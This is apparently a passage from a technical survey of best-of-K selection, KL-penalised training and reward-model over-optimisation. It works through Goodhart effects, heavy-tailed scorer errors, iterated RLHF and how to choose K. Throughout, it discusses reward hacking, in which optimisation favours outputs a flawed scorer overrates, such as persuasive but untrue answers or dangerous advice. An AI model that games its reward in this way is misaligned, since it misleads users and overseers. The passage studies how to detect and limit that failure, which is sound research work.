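Nearly all the difference came from hard prompts, especially those that specified one object's position relative to another. On these, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other four fifths of the prompts, having a person choose from three of the original model's images was about as good as taking one from the trained model.

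The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 tries each, while the original solved 3 that the trained model missed. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of those 20. Training had mostly made rare successes common, which is useful when the scorer is right, but it can also make rare mistakes common if the scorer wrongly rewards them.

Each method did better under the judge that most resembled its own scorer. The judge similar to the detector used as the training reward showed nearly twice the gap between the methods that people saw in the first human check. The judge similar to the picker used in best-of-16 selection showed no gap. Bhatnagar's main comparison used different scorers for selection and training, so it can't show which method makes better use of the same scorer.

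### Is filtering safer than training with a KL penalty?

Alignment researchers have argued over whether filtering, which means selecting outputs from an unchanged model, is safer in principle than reinforcement learning. The case for filtering starts from correlations between qualities of the model's drafts. Suppose people reward persuasive answers, and persuasiveness and truthfulness are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The most persuasive of sixteen drafts will be about 1.77 standard deviations more persuasive than average and about 0.88 standard deviations more truthful. Training could reach the same persuasiveness by strengthening only the habits that make an answer sound confident, which would leave truthfulness at the average. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because training, unlike filtering, intervenes on what produces the score.

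Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, provide the main reply. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is now the strength of the penalty. In the notation of *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's later thesis, the best possible model for this objective is

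$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The teacher gives output x the probability π₀(x), r(x) is the output's proxy score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If one output scores β points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the teacher as the prior and the score as the evidence.

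The formula multiplies the probabilities of answers with the same score by the same amount, so among equally persuasive answers, the proportion of true ones is the same as under the teacher. Best-of-K selection also has this property if it breaks ties at random. If training reaches the optimum, it has only reweighted the teacher's outputs by score, and it hasn't broken the correlation in the way the argument for filtering describes.

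A counterexample from the same debate shows that the kind of reweighting still matters. In it, a teacher is equally likely to write any of a million and one sentences. A million are ordinary, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one is a bad sentence that the scorer mistakenly gives 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary ones and the bad one, so a random pick from them is bad about once in 10,000 times. Best-of-100 selection fails at almost the same rate, and its ordinary winners score 99 on average.

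With a KL penalty, the size of the mistaken score matters. A model that always writes the bad sentence has a KL divergence of ln 1,000,001, or about 13.8 nats, from the teacher. The penalty is 13.8β and the gain over an average sentence is about 99,950 points, so the two balance when β is about 7,200.

| Penalty strength β | Chance of the bad sentence | Average score of the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
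| 21,700 | 0.01% | 50.04 |
| 7,200 | 50% | 50.1 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |
| 1 | practically 100% | 99 |

Best-of-100 selection improves the ordinary sentences while keeping the bad sentence rare, but no value of β does both. A penalty strong enough to keep the bad sentence rare leaves the ordinary sentences almost unchanged, and one weak enough to improve them makes the model write the bad sentence every time.

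Sessa and colleagues help explain the difference by showing that best-of-K selection is itself the optimum of a KL-penalised problem, with ln u as the reward instead of the proxy score and β = 1/(K − 1). This reward depends only on an output's rank and never exceeds zero, so a score of 100,000 counts for no more than a score of 101. They conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer can get a similar effect in training by capping every score at 100. With the cap and β = 1, the chance of the bad sentence in the example drops back to about one in 10,000.

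Selecting by rank doesn't prevent repeated optimisation from amplifying a scorer's mistakes. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives a bad sentence the top score, and the model initially produces that sentence with a probability of almost exactly one in a million. After five rounds at K = 16, with the model perfectly learning the distribution of selected outputs each time, it would produce the sentence about 65% of the time. This would be true whether the sentence scored 100,000 or 101, because only its rank affects selection.

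The reply from Bayesian inference also depends on training reaching the optimum. Real training scores only a limited sample of outputs, and a network may be unable to represent the reweighted distribution. If the network can rely more on checking facts or more on confident phrasing, but not both, training will favour whichever raises the score more easily. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that developers often stop training at a chosen KL divergence, and doubts that the mathematical result covers that case. It still treats the result as a useful guide to practice.

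Filtering may look safe partly because people choose from so few drafts. Reinforcement learning can easily find outputs that are e^30, or about ten trillion, times less likely under the teacher than under the trained model. No one draws ten trillion drafts, and if someone did, the highest-scoring one might be terrible. Gao and colleagues also found similar curves for the two methods at equal proxy scores, which is evidence against a large difference in kind. The better argument for one-shot filtering is that its worst case depends only on K and the teacher, whereas the safety of penalised training depends on how large the scorer's errors are and how well the training works.

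### Fresh labels between rounds

Everything so far assumes that the scorer never changes. Developers can instead have people compare the student's new outputs, then retrain the scorer before the next round. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains the usual reason for retraining. The scorer learned from the original model's outputs, few of which deserved a high score, so it becomes unreliable as the student's scores climb. New labels cover the kinds of outputs the student now produces, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

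Fresh labels can sometimes catch a fault that starts in one draft in a million. Suppose labellers examine 2,000 of the student's drafts after each round of best-of-16 selection. They should expect to see 0.03 cases of the mould advice after the first round, about 0.5 after the second and about eight after the third. If they recognise the advice as dangerous, the retrained scorer can score it lower while it is still in fewer than one draft in 200. With a fixed scorer, two more rounds would put it in 65% of drafts. But eight examples may not be enough to correct the scorer, and if the labellers find the advice convincing, their labels will confirm the scorer's mistake.

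Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and retrains the scorer before each one. Each stage gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), with β again the coefficient from their curve, and k such stages add up to

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The fresh labels contribute βd ln k. Splitting the same run into k stages without retraining the scorer would contribute nothing. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances d add up. In this estimate, fresh labels don't change the α term, so they don't remove the regressional loss from random errors in the scorer.

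Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of labelling rounds, k. Under the formula, the peak moves k times further out and becomes k times as high, so if it held for every k, doubling the number of rounds would always double the best possible gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the practice over four rounds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters again stood in for people, labelling pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The model in training had 410 million parameters, and the proxy scorers had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds with fresh labels, true quality stayed above its starting level even past that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little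 over-optimisation remained after the fourth, so the gains tailed off much sooner than the formula would suggest if taken literally.

The new scorer worked best when trained on the labels from all rounds together. Combining scorers from different rounds was less effective with the smaller scorers, though some combinations of the larger ones worked nearly as well.

The starting point of each round mattered as well. The most reliable approach was to return to the original model each time and optimise it against the improved scorer. When the team instead continued from the latest student, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and in rounds three and four its average true quality was still no better than at the start. Its outputs had also become less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of outputs to work with. Starting from a blend of older and newer models gave steady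 improvement, but within four rounds it didn't match the results of returning to the original. Returning to the original keeps shifts from accumulating across rounds, but Wolf and colleagues note that it also limits how far the model can eventually improve.

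## When does a larger K make the true result worse?

With a frozen teacher and a fixed scorer, K is the only setting left to choose. A larger K always raises the average proxy score. The scorer's errors, mostly those on rare outputs, determine whether the answers also improve.

A larger K always helps in the simplest case, the earlier winner's-curse example, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. As K grows, the winner's expected true quality rises half as much as its expected proxy score. From K = 16 to K = 1,000, the expected score rises from 2.50 to 4.58, and the expected quality rises from 1.25 to 2.29.

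Given two random drafts, this scorer ranks the worse one higher a quarter of the time. More draws still help because its errors are no larger on bad drafts than on good ones, and because very large errors are extremely rare.

### A rare trick

Now suppose that one draft in a thousand is a trick. It might be an answer about bread that recommends eating the mould, written in a style that the scorer rates highly. The trick gets the highest score whenever it appears, but its true quality is −5. The other drafts are as before.

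All K drafts are ordinary with probability 0.999^K. The winner's expected quality is then κ_K/√2, where κ_K is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Otherwise a trick wins and the quality is −5. Together these give

$$E[\text{quality}] = 0.999^K\,\frac{\kappa_K}{\sqrt{2}} - 5\,(1-0.999^K)$$

At K = 16, the ordinary drafts contribute 0.984 × 1.249 = 1.229 and the trick takes away 0.016 × 5 = 0.079, which leaves 1.15.

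| K | Chance that a trick wins | Expected quality of an ordinary winner | Expected quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 350 | 30% | 2.07 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −2.32 |

Average true quality peaks at about K = 43. At that point, one more draft improves an ordinary winner by about 0.0065 points. It also has a one in a thousand chance of being a trick that lowers quality by about 6.5 points, an average loss of the same 0.0065. Beyond the peak, the gain from each extra draft keeps shrinking, while the chance that it is a trick stays at one in a thousand.

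If the trick were ten times rarer, the peak would move to about K = 320, and expected quality there would be about 1.8. The best K therefore depends on a fault that a developer may never have seen. Developers can't find the best K from the average proxy score, because it rises at every K in the table. Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in 2022.

### Light and heavy tails

That argument relies on a single extreme error. A more general approach is to look at the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023) shows that how hard one should optimise for a flawed measurement is very sensitive to this tail. It again models the score as true quality plus an independent error, but neither has to be normally distributed.

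When quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from both being moderately high. By probability density, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times likelier to come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3 than from a quality of 0 and an error of 6. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which fall much more slowly. A score of 100 is then about 63 times likelier to come entirely from one of the two than from an even split. The highest-scoring drafts are therefore either excellent with small errors or ordinary with very large errors, and nearly all of these drafts are ordinary if the errors have the heavier tail.

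Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into theorems. They call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Two of their results concern conditioning, which here means keeping only outputs that score above a threshold:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality above the threshold returns to the teacher's average as the threshold rises.
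- If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

Both results also hold for best-of-K selection when K is very large. If no scores tie, picking the best of K gives the same distribution as choosing a threshold at random and then taking a random draft that scores above it. As K grows, this threshold moves to the top of the score range.

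When errors are heavy-tailed, quality can rise under light selection and then fall back to its starting level as selection gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another. They note that quality can't end up below its starting level in the limit of strong selection if quality and error are independent.

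In the rare-trick example it falls much further, to below −2 at K = 1,000, even though the errors there have a light tail. This can happen because the largest errors all occur on bad drafts, so quality and error aren't independent. Another commenter on the post considered independence implausible for this reason. An expert who reads a research proposal usually judges it well, but a proposal full of clever manipulation could be both very bad and very highly rated. A third commenter described a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which everything people value draws on the same limited resources. An optimiser whose objective includes only some of those things takes resources away from the rest, so a high score means lower quality.

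Even a dependence between error and quality that looks harmless can stop expected quality from growing without limit as K grows. A further comment gives a case in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of one. The error has a standard deviation of two if quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This scorer is perfect on the best drafts and right on average everywhere. But a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a draft of quality 1 with an error of 9 than from a draft of quality 10. The comment tentatively puts the limit of expected quality at zero, but it is 1, the top of the range where the scorer is noisy. If the same noise applied to every draft, expected quality would keep rising, so making the scorer more accurate on excellent drafts makes selection worse when K is large.

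### A separate result about KL penalties

The other theorems of Kwa and colleagues concern training with a KL penalty, where heavy tails cause a different problem. Suppose the teacher's scores are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. Someone retrains the model to produce outputs scoring above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least 10 points to the average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 but only about 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000, because the retrained model then produces these high-scoring outputs just once in 100,000 outputs.

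The 10 could be any number, so with a heavy-tailed score, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the enormous scores are errors, such a model is no better than the teacher. A light tail rules this out. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t), gaining the same 10 points would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats, however large t was.

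At t = 1,000,000, the retraining made the top outputs ten million times as likely, while best-of-16 selection can make any output at most 16 times as likely.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but training won't necessarily find one. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence and the score would more likely grow together, which could still improve quality. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best penalised model grows without limit as the penalty weakens. A bounded score would also prevent the failure.

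To see which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short outputs from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found received 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. Best-of-K selection would need a K of nearly two million to move the outputs that far.

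This is encouraging, but it covers only two fairly small scorers from 2024 or earlier. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. They also don't show that the errors are independent of quality, and a trick that occurs one time in a thousand can do harm without any heavy tail.

### A bound with the best K in the middle

Developers rarely know the shape of the errors or how they depend on quality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* assumes only that quality and scores both run from 0 to a maximum R, and that the scorer's average squared error on the teacher's own drafts is some number ε². It then examines how far the winner's average quality can fall short of what a better model would achieve, a shortfall called the regret.

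The bound also depends on how well the teacher covers the better model's outputs. The paper measures this with a coefficient C, the density ratio of the better model to the teacher, averaged over the better model's outputs. A high C means poor coverage. If the teacher answers correctly a fifth of the time, and the better model gives only the teacher's correct answers, each five times as often as the teacher does, then C is 5.

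Once K is large enough compared with C, and leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{K} + \varepsilon\sqrt{K}$$

The search term accounts for the risk that no draft is as good as the better model's answers. It has K in the denominator, so it falls as K grows. The error term, ε√K, grows with K and accounts for the risk of choosing a draft that the scorer overrates.

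With ε = 0.05, C = 5, R = 1 and all constants set to one, the sum has its minimum near K = 70:

| K | Search term | Error term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| 70 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Regret can't exceed 1 here, so the bound is informative only between about K = 20 and K = 370, and even its minimum allows a loss of 63% of the range. The true constants may also be well above or below one. The calculation does show how the best K changes with the error. Halving the error to 0.025 shifts the minimum to about K = 130 and lowers it to 0.43.

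The error term grows with √K because a scorer with a small average error may make all its mistakes on a few drafts. Suppose the scorer is exact except on a sixteenth of the teacher's drafts, which it overrates by 0.2. Its average squared error is 0.04/16 = 0.0025, so ε is 0.05. At K = 16, at least one of these overrated drafts appears 64% of the time. If they are worse than the other drafts by just under 0.2, one is selected whenever any appear, and the average loss is nearly 0.13. For general K, the worst case has errors of size ε√K on a fraction 1/K of the drafts.

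The paper proves a matching lower bound. For any K above some minimum, best-of-K selection loses about ε√K in some cases, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that in some cases no choice of K brings the loss below about ε^(2/3), even with good coverage. The corresponding limit for any method is √C × ε/4. Ignoring constants and coverage, best-of-K selection with a scorer of ε = 0.001 would lose 0.01, ten times what the best possible method could achieve.

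This disadvantage disappears when answers are either right or wrong. In the example with C = 5, the better model makes every correct answer exactly five times as likely, so no single answer needs a large increase. The search term becomes e^(−K/5), which shrinks much faster. With the same ε and the constants again set to one, regret reaches its minimum of 0.24 when K is 17 or 18. Best-of-K with a well-chosen K then performs close to the best any method can.

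### A remedy that penalises large density ratios

In best-of-K selection, K controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes InferenceTimePessimism, which controls the two separately. It looks for the distribution that maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the teacher, which is half the amount by which the average density ratio exceeds one. KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the retraining example above, KL divergence fell from 0.08 to 0.00015 nats, but the average density ratio stayed at about 100.

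The procedure works as follows.

1. Draw K drafts from the teacher and score them.
2. Choose a cutoff λ. Each draft gets a weight of (score − λ)/β if it scores above the cutoff and zero if it doesn't, and λ must make the average weight equal to one.
3. Compute the largest weight any output could get, M = (R − λ)/β.
4. Go through a set of drafts and accept each with a probability of its weight divided by M. Return the first accepted draft. If none is accepted, return one extra draft from the teacher.

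For example, suppose four drafts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The cutoff is 0.5, because this gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. M is 5, so the procedure accepts the 0.6 draft with 20% probability and the 0.8 draft with 60% probability. Plain best-of-4 would always return the 0.8 draft.

No output can become more than about M times as likely as it is under the teacher, where M depends on β and the cutoff. Drawing more drafts makes the procedure more precise without loosening this limit. The paper proves that, with the right β, the regret is at most about √C × ε, which matches the lower limit for any method. In the example with ε = 0.05 and C = 5, the right β is about 0.022 and the procedure needs roughly 300 drafts. With constants set to one, the three terms of the procedure's regret bound add up to 0.34, compared with 0.63 for best-of-K selection.

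A KL penalty wouldn't work as well here. Its optimum can make an output e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the teacher, so sampling from that optimum using the teacher's drafts could take an impractical number of draws. In some cases, its regret is also too high for every β.

The team tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems with known answers, using 20,000 answers per problem from each teacher. With a weak scorer of 1.4 billion parameters, called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-K selection rose and then fell as K grew. The regularised method kept improving. These are the results for the teacher Phi-3-Mini, with K = 8,192 for best-of-K selection and the best β for the regularised method:

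| Scorer | Size | Change in accuracy, best of 8,192 | Change in accuracy, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-K selection did worse than the teacher only with the weakest scorer. With that scorer, the regularised method's gain was within its margin of error, so it mainly prevented harm. With the two larger scorers, best-of-K was not visibly worse than the regularised method, even at 8,192 draws. The comparison also favoured the regularised method, because the team tuned β but not K. On two other benchmarks, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The team suggests that this is because all the tasks had right or wrong answers, where theory predicts that best-of-K selection does well.

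### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-K selection more favorably than the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They point out that for open-ended writing, we observe only which of two answers people choose, not true quality as a number. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer is selected.

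They therefore measure success by the win rate, the chance that the selected draft is better than a fresh draft from the teacher, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two random drafts is better. In these terms, the guarantee for best-of-K selection with a well-chosen K is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for any method that only samples and scores the teacher's drafts.

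Too large a K still does harm. If no scores tie, the best of K beats a fresh draft according to the scorer with probability K/(K + 1). Selection makes no draft more than K times as likely, so if the scorer misorders a fraction e of random pairs, it misorders at most a fraction Ke of pairs that include a winner. The true win rate is therefore at least

$$\frac{K}{K+1} - Ke$$

If the scorer misorders 1% of pairs, this guarantees a win rate of 81% at K = 9, 78% at K = 16 and 34% at K = 64. At K = 99, it guarantees nothing.

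These are worst cases, in which all the scorer's mistakes fall on the drafts that win. The scorer in the opening example misorders 25% of pairs, so the formula gives no useful guarantee at any K. Yet in that example the best of 16 drafts has a win rate of about 83%, and that rate keeps rising with K. A developer can't use the two worst-case theories to predict how harmful a given K will be without evidence about which drafts the scorer gets wrong.

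The two papers count losses differently, so their results don't contradict each other. Average quality depends on how bad a mistake is, while the win rate depends only on whether the draft lost. Suppose the trick in the earlier example had a quality of −500 instead of −5. Average quality would then fall with every extra draw, starting from the second. The win rate would still peak at about 85% near K = 50 and drop to 36% at K = 1,000. The earlier paper's proof that best-of-K selection is suboptimal relies on rare outputs with a large effect on average quality, and Sriraman and Block note that such outputs hardly affect the win rate. They also prove that a small pairwise error gives no general guarantee about average quality. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and the papers' results do too.

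Whether to use win rate or average quality depends on what the answers are for. Win rate may be the better measure for choosing between versions of a bedtime story. For the bread question, advice that makes a reader ill is worse than a dull paragraph, and average quality takes this into account.

Sriraman and Block also offer a simpler way to draw more drafts safely, which is to draw N drafts and return a random one from the top N/M by score. With N = 1,600 and M = 16, the pick comes from the 100 highest-scoring drafts. This method is a quantilizer applied to a finite sample. Its guarantee depends on M times the pairwise error, plus a coverage term and a 1/N term, so drawing more drafts can only improve the guarantee. Measured by win rate, the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than this one in some cases. But someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-K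 selection to remain more common wherever people can tune K.

### Limited and unlimited optimisation

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a much broader argument for limiting optimisation. It concerns an AI agent that acts in the world to maximise a fixed score for outcomes, which its designer sets in advance as a stand-in for what people want.

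*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two agents that know nothing about what people want. An agent that acts at random, like a robot with an untrained network, falls over and achieves little. A highly capable agent that maximises a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and people lose most of what they value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two. This is a stronger meaning than in catastrophic Goodhart, where quality only returns to its starting level. Under this definition, harm alone isn't enough. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but a catastrophe would undo much of what people have built.

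Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the information a score must contain about people's preferences for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. The bound is a KL divergence divided by a probability. The divergence compares the threshold with the value of optimising a random objective, and the probability is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome. If that probability is small, the score has to identify many safe outcomes so that the agent can reach at least one.

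Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the value of optimising a random objective is about 0.01, and each outcome is achievable with a chance of one in a million. The KL divergence is about 2.3 bits, so the score needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so collecting that much information would take over two million comparisons, far more than the 64,000 that Stiennon and colleagues collected for summaries. That might be feasible, but Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is prohibitive because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes.

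The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes and argues that the requirement would probably stay very large, but it leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The argument therefore depends heavily on an assumption that doesn't fit people's preferences, which have a lot of structure.

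Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisation, where a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the policies that do best without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. If there is some chance that a few of these policies are truly better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some score and some level of optimisation will make the agent do better than these policies do on average. The same kind of score that leads to catastrophe under unlimited optimisation can therefore be useful when optimisation is limited.

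The theorem doesn't show how to find that level or guarantee that a particular learned scorer will be useful at any level. It also starts from uninformed policies, which are safe because they are incompetent, whereas a frozen teacher that is a modern language model already knows a great deal and can write harmful text competently. Marklund and colleagues leave open when an AI system with frozen parameters is safe.

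## What K has worked in practice, and how can it be set?

No single K has worked everywhere. In WebGPT, OpenAI found that choosing from only four drafts gave people noticeably better answers. In the arithmetic experiments with Phi-3-Mini, the two largest scorers still raised accuracy by 12 or 13% at K = 8,192. Khalaf and colleagues trained some small scorers for which the best K was 1, because any selection lowered true quality.

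How much accuracy falls at large K depends on the task, even when the teacher and scorer stay the same. *From Curiosity to Caution* used the scorer OASST to choose among answers from Llama 3.2 3B. By K = 512, accuracy had fallen from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, and from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. A developer who settled on K = 512 after seeing the proxy scores would incur these losses.

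### Measuring the curve

To find the best K, someone has to judge the true quality of some drafts. OpenAI describes a method that uses one set of N drafts to estimate the result for every K up to N. This is better than the obvious method of running best-of-K selection many times at each K and averaging the results, which wastes most of the judgements.

Sort the N drafts from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and imagine every possible group of K drafts. The draft at rank i wins a group when the other K − 1 members all come from the i − 1 drafts below it. Counting these groups gives the draft's weight, so the estimated true quality of best-of-K selection is

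$$\hat Q_K=\sum_{i=K}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{K-1}}{\binom{N}{K}}\,q_i$$

where q_i is the true quality of the draft at rank i, and the symbol with N above K is the number of ways to choose K things from N.

Suppose four drafts have true qualities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, in order of rising proxy score.

| K | Weights, from lowest score to highest | Estimated true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.58 |
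| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 |

The draft with the highest score isn't the best one, so quality falls once K is large enough that this draft is selected every time. In practice, the developer averages estimates of quality over many prompts.

N should be several times the largest K of interest, because at K = N a single draft carries all the weight and the estimate is noisy. A labeller needn't judge all N drafts, though. With N = 64 and K = 16, the sixteen highest-scoring drafts carry 99.5% of the weight, so judging only those gives almost the same estimate.

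The measured curve can easily miss rare faults. Judging 64 drafts for each of 100 prompts should turn up about six examples of a one-in-a-thousand fault, but almost certainly none of a one-in-a-million fault. The peak of the curve is also the highest of several noisy estimates, so it tends to overstate the true quality at that K (the winner's curse), and it's worth checking the chosen K on new prompts.

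Both problems are reasons to choose a K somewhat below the measured peak. In the earlier rare-trick example, true quality peaked at K = 43. Stopping at K = 16 loses only about 0.12 of 1.27 points and cuts the chance of selecting the trick from 4.2% to 1.6%.

### More comparisons allow a larger K

A scorer trained on more comparisons should tolerate harder selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out how much harder, first in theory and then by experiment, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

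Their model treats the true qualities of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. If the scorer has M comparisons to learn from, and selection moves the outputs by at most D nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. Shifting a quality-blind teacher's output distribution by a KL divergence of D nats can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2D), however good the scorer is. For best-of-16 selection, D is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92σ, close to the 1.77σ gain from a perfect scorer.

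The amount of data also limits the gain from selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2pM. For normal draws, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The paper also shows that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come close to this bound. This set contains every pair within a small group of answers. The number of pairs is about half the square of the group's size, so M comparisons cover only about √(2M) answers. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, which is why the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of up to √2 when both D and M are large.

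For best-of-K selection, D is roughly ln K − 1. If D should grow in proportion to ln M, K should grow as a power of M, between √M and M. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify a K about three to ten times as large. The law doesn't give a starting K, because p is a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real scorer.

The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. It assumes that the scorer makes the best possible estimate from the data, though real scorers can do worse. Under that assumption, too large a K wastes drafts but doesn't lower quality.

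The experiment used 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public collection of questions people have asked chatbots. For each prompt, the team drew 600 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better answer in each pair. The team trained proxy scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. It then tested best-of-K selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest true quality that selection with each scorer reached at any K.

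This peak rose roughly linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest scorer, a linear fit in √(ln M) had an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The fits for ln M and the predicted √(ln M) are too close to tell apart for that scorer, but √(ln M) fit better for the two larger scorers. Reweighting the answers by the exponential of their scores, as an ideal KL-penalised model would, gave nearly the same results as best-of-K selection.

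The team also added noise to the labels, which changed about a third of them. The fits were then slightly worse, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

If the fitted line continues, returns from more data will diminish slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about 30% of the improvement that came from going from 600 to 300,000. However, the team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so some of the benefit may come from a wider range of prompts. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't test the prediction about how the best K grows.

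### How often can the curve turn?

Khalaf and colleagues prove that average true quality changes direction at most once as K grows, so a developer who has found a peak can stop looking for a better K. The curve can take four shapes, depending on how true quality changes along the scorer's ranking of the teacher's outputs.

| At the bottom of the ranking, a higher score means | At the top, a higher score means | As K grows, average true quality |
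|---|---|---|
| better outputs | better outputs | keeps rising |
| better outputs | worse outputs | rises, then falls |
| worse outputs | better outputs | falls, then rises |
| worse outputs | worse outputs | keeps falling |

They call the second shape reward hacking and the third "reward grokking". To illustrate reward hacking, they set true quality proportional to u^12(1 − u), where u is again the fraction of the teacher's outputs that score lower. Quality peaks at the 92nd percentile of the ranking and drops to zero at the top. If the best output has quality 1, a single draft averages 0.19. Best-of-K selection averages 0.68 at K = 12 and K = 13, and 0.27 at K = 100.

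How long quality keeps rising as K grows depends on where quality peaks in the scorer's ranking. Suppose quality is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is a draft's rank scaled from 0 to 1. Quality then peaks at the median, and choosing from two drafts does no better on average than taking one, while choosing from three does worse.

As stated, though, the theorem is too general. It allows true quality to vary along the ranking in any way, as long as it is bounded, and a simple example breaks it. Let true quality be u − u^100 + u^10,000. Quality rises with the score for most of the ranking, collapses in roughly the top 1%, and recovers at the extreme top. The average for best-of-K selection is

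$$\frac{K}{K+1}-\frac{K}{K+100}+\frac{K}{K+10{,}000}$$

The average rises to 0.82 at K = 10, falls to 0.18 near K = 1,000, and rises again to 0.91 at K = 100,000.

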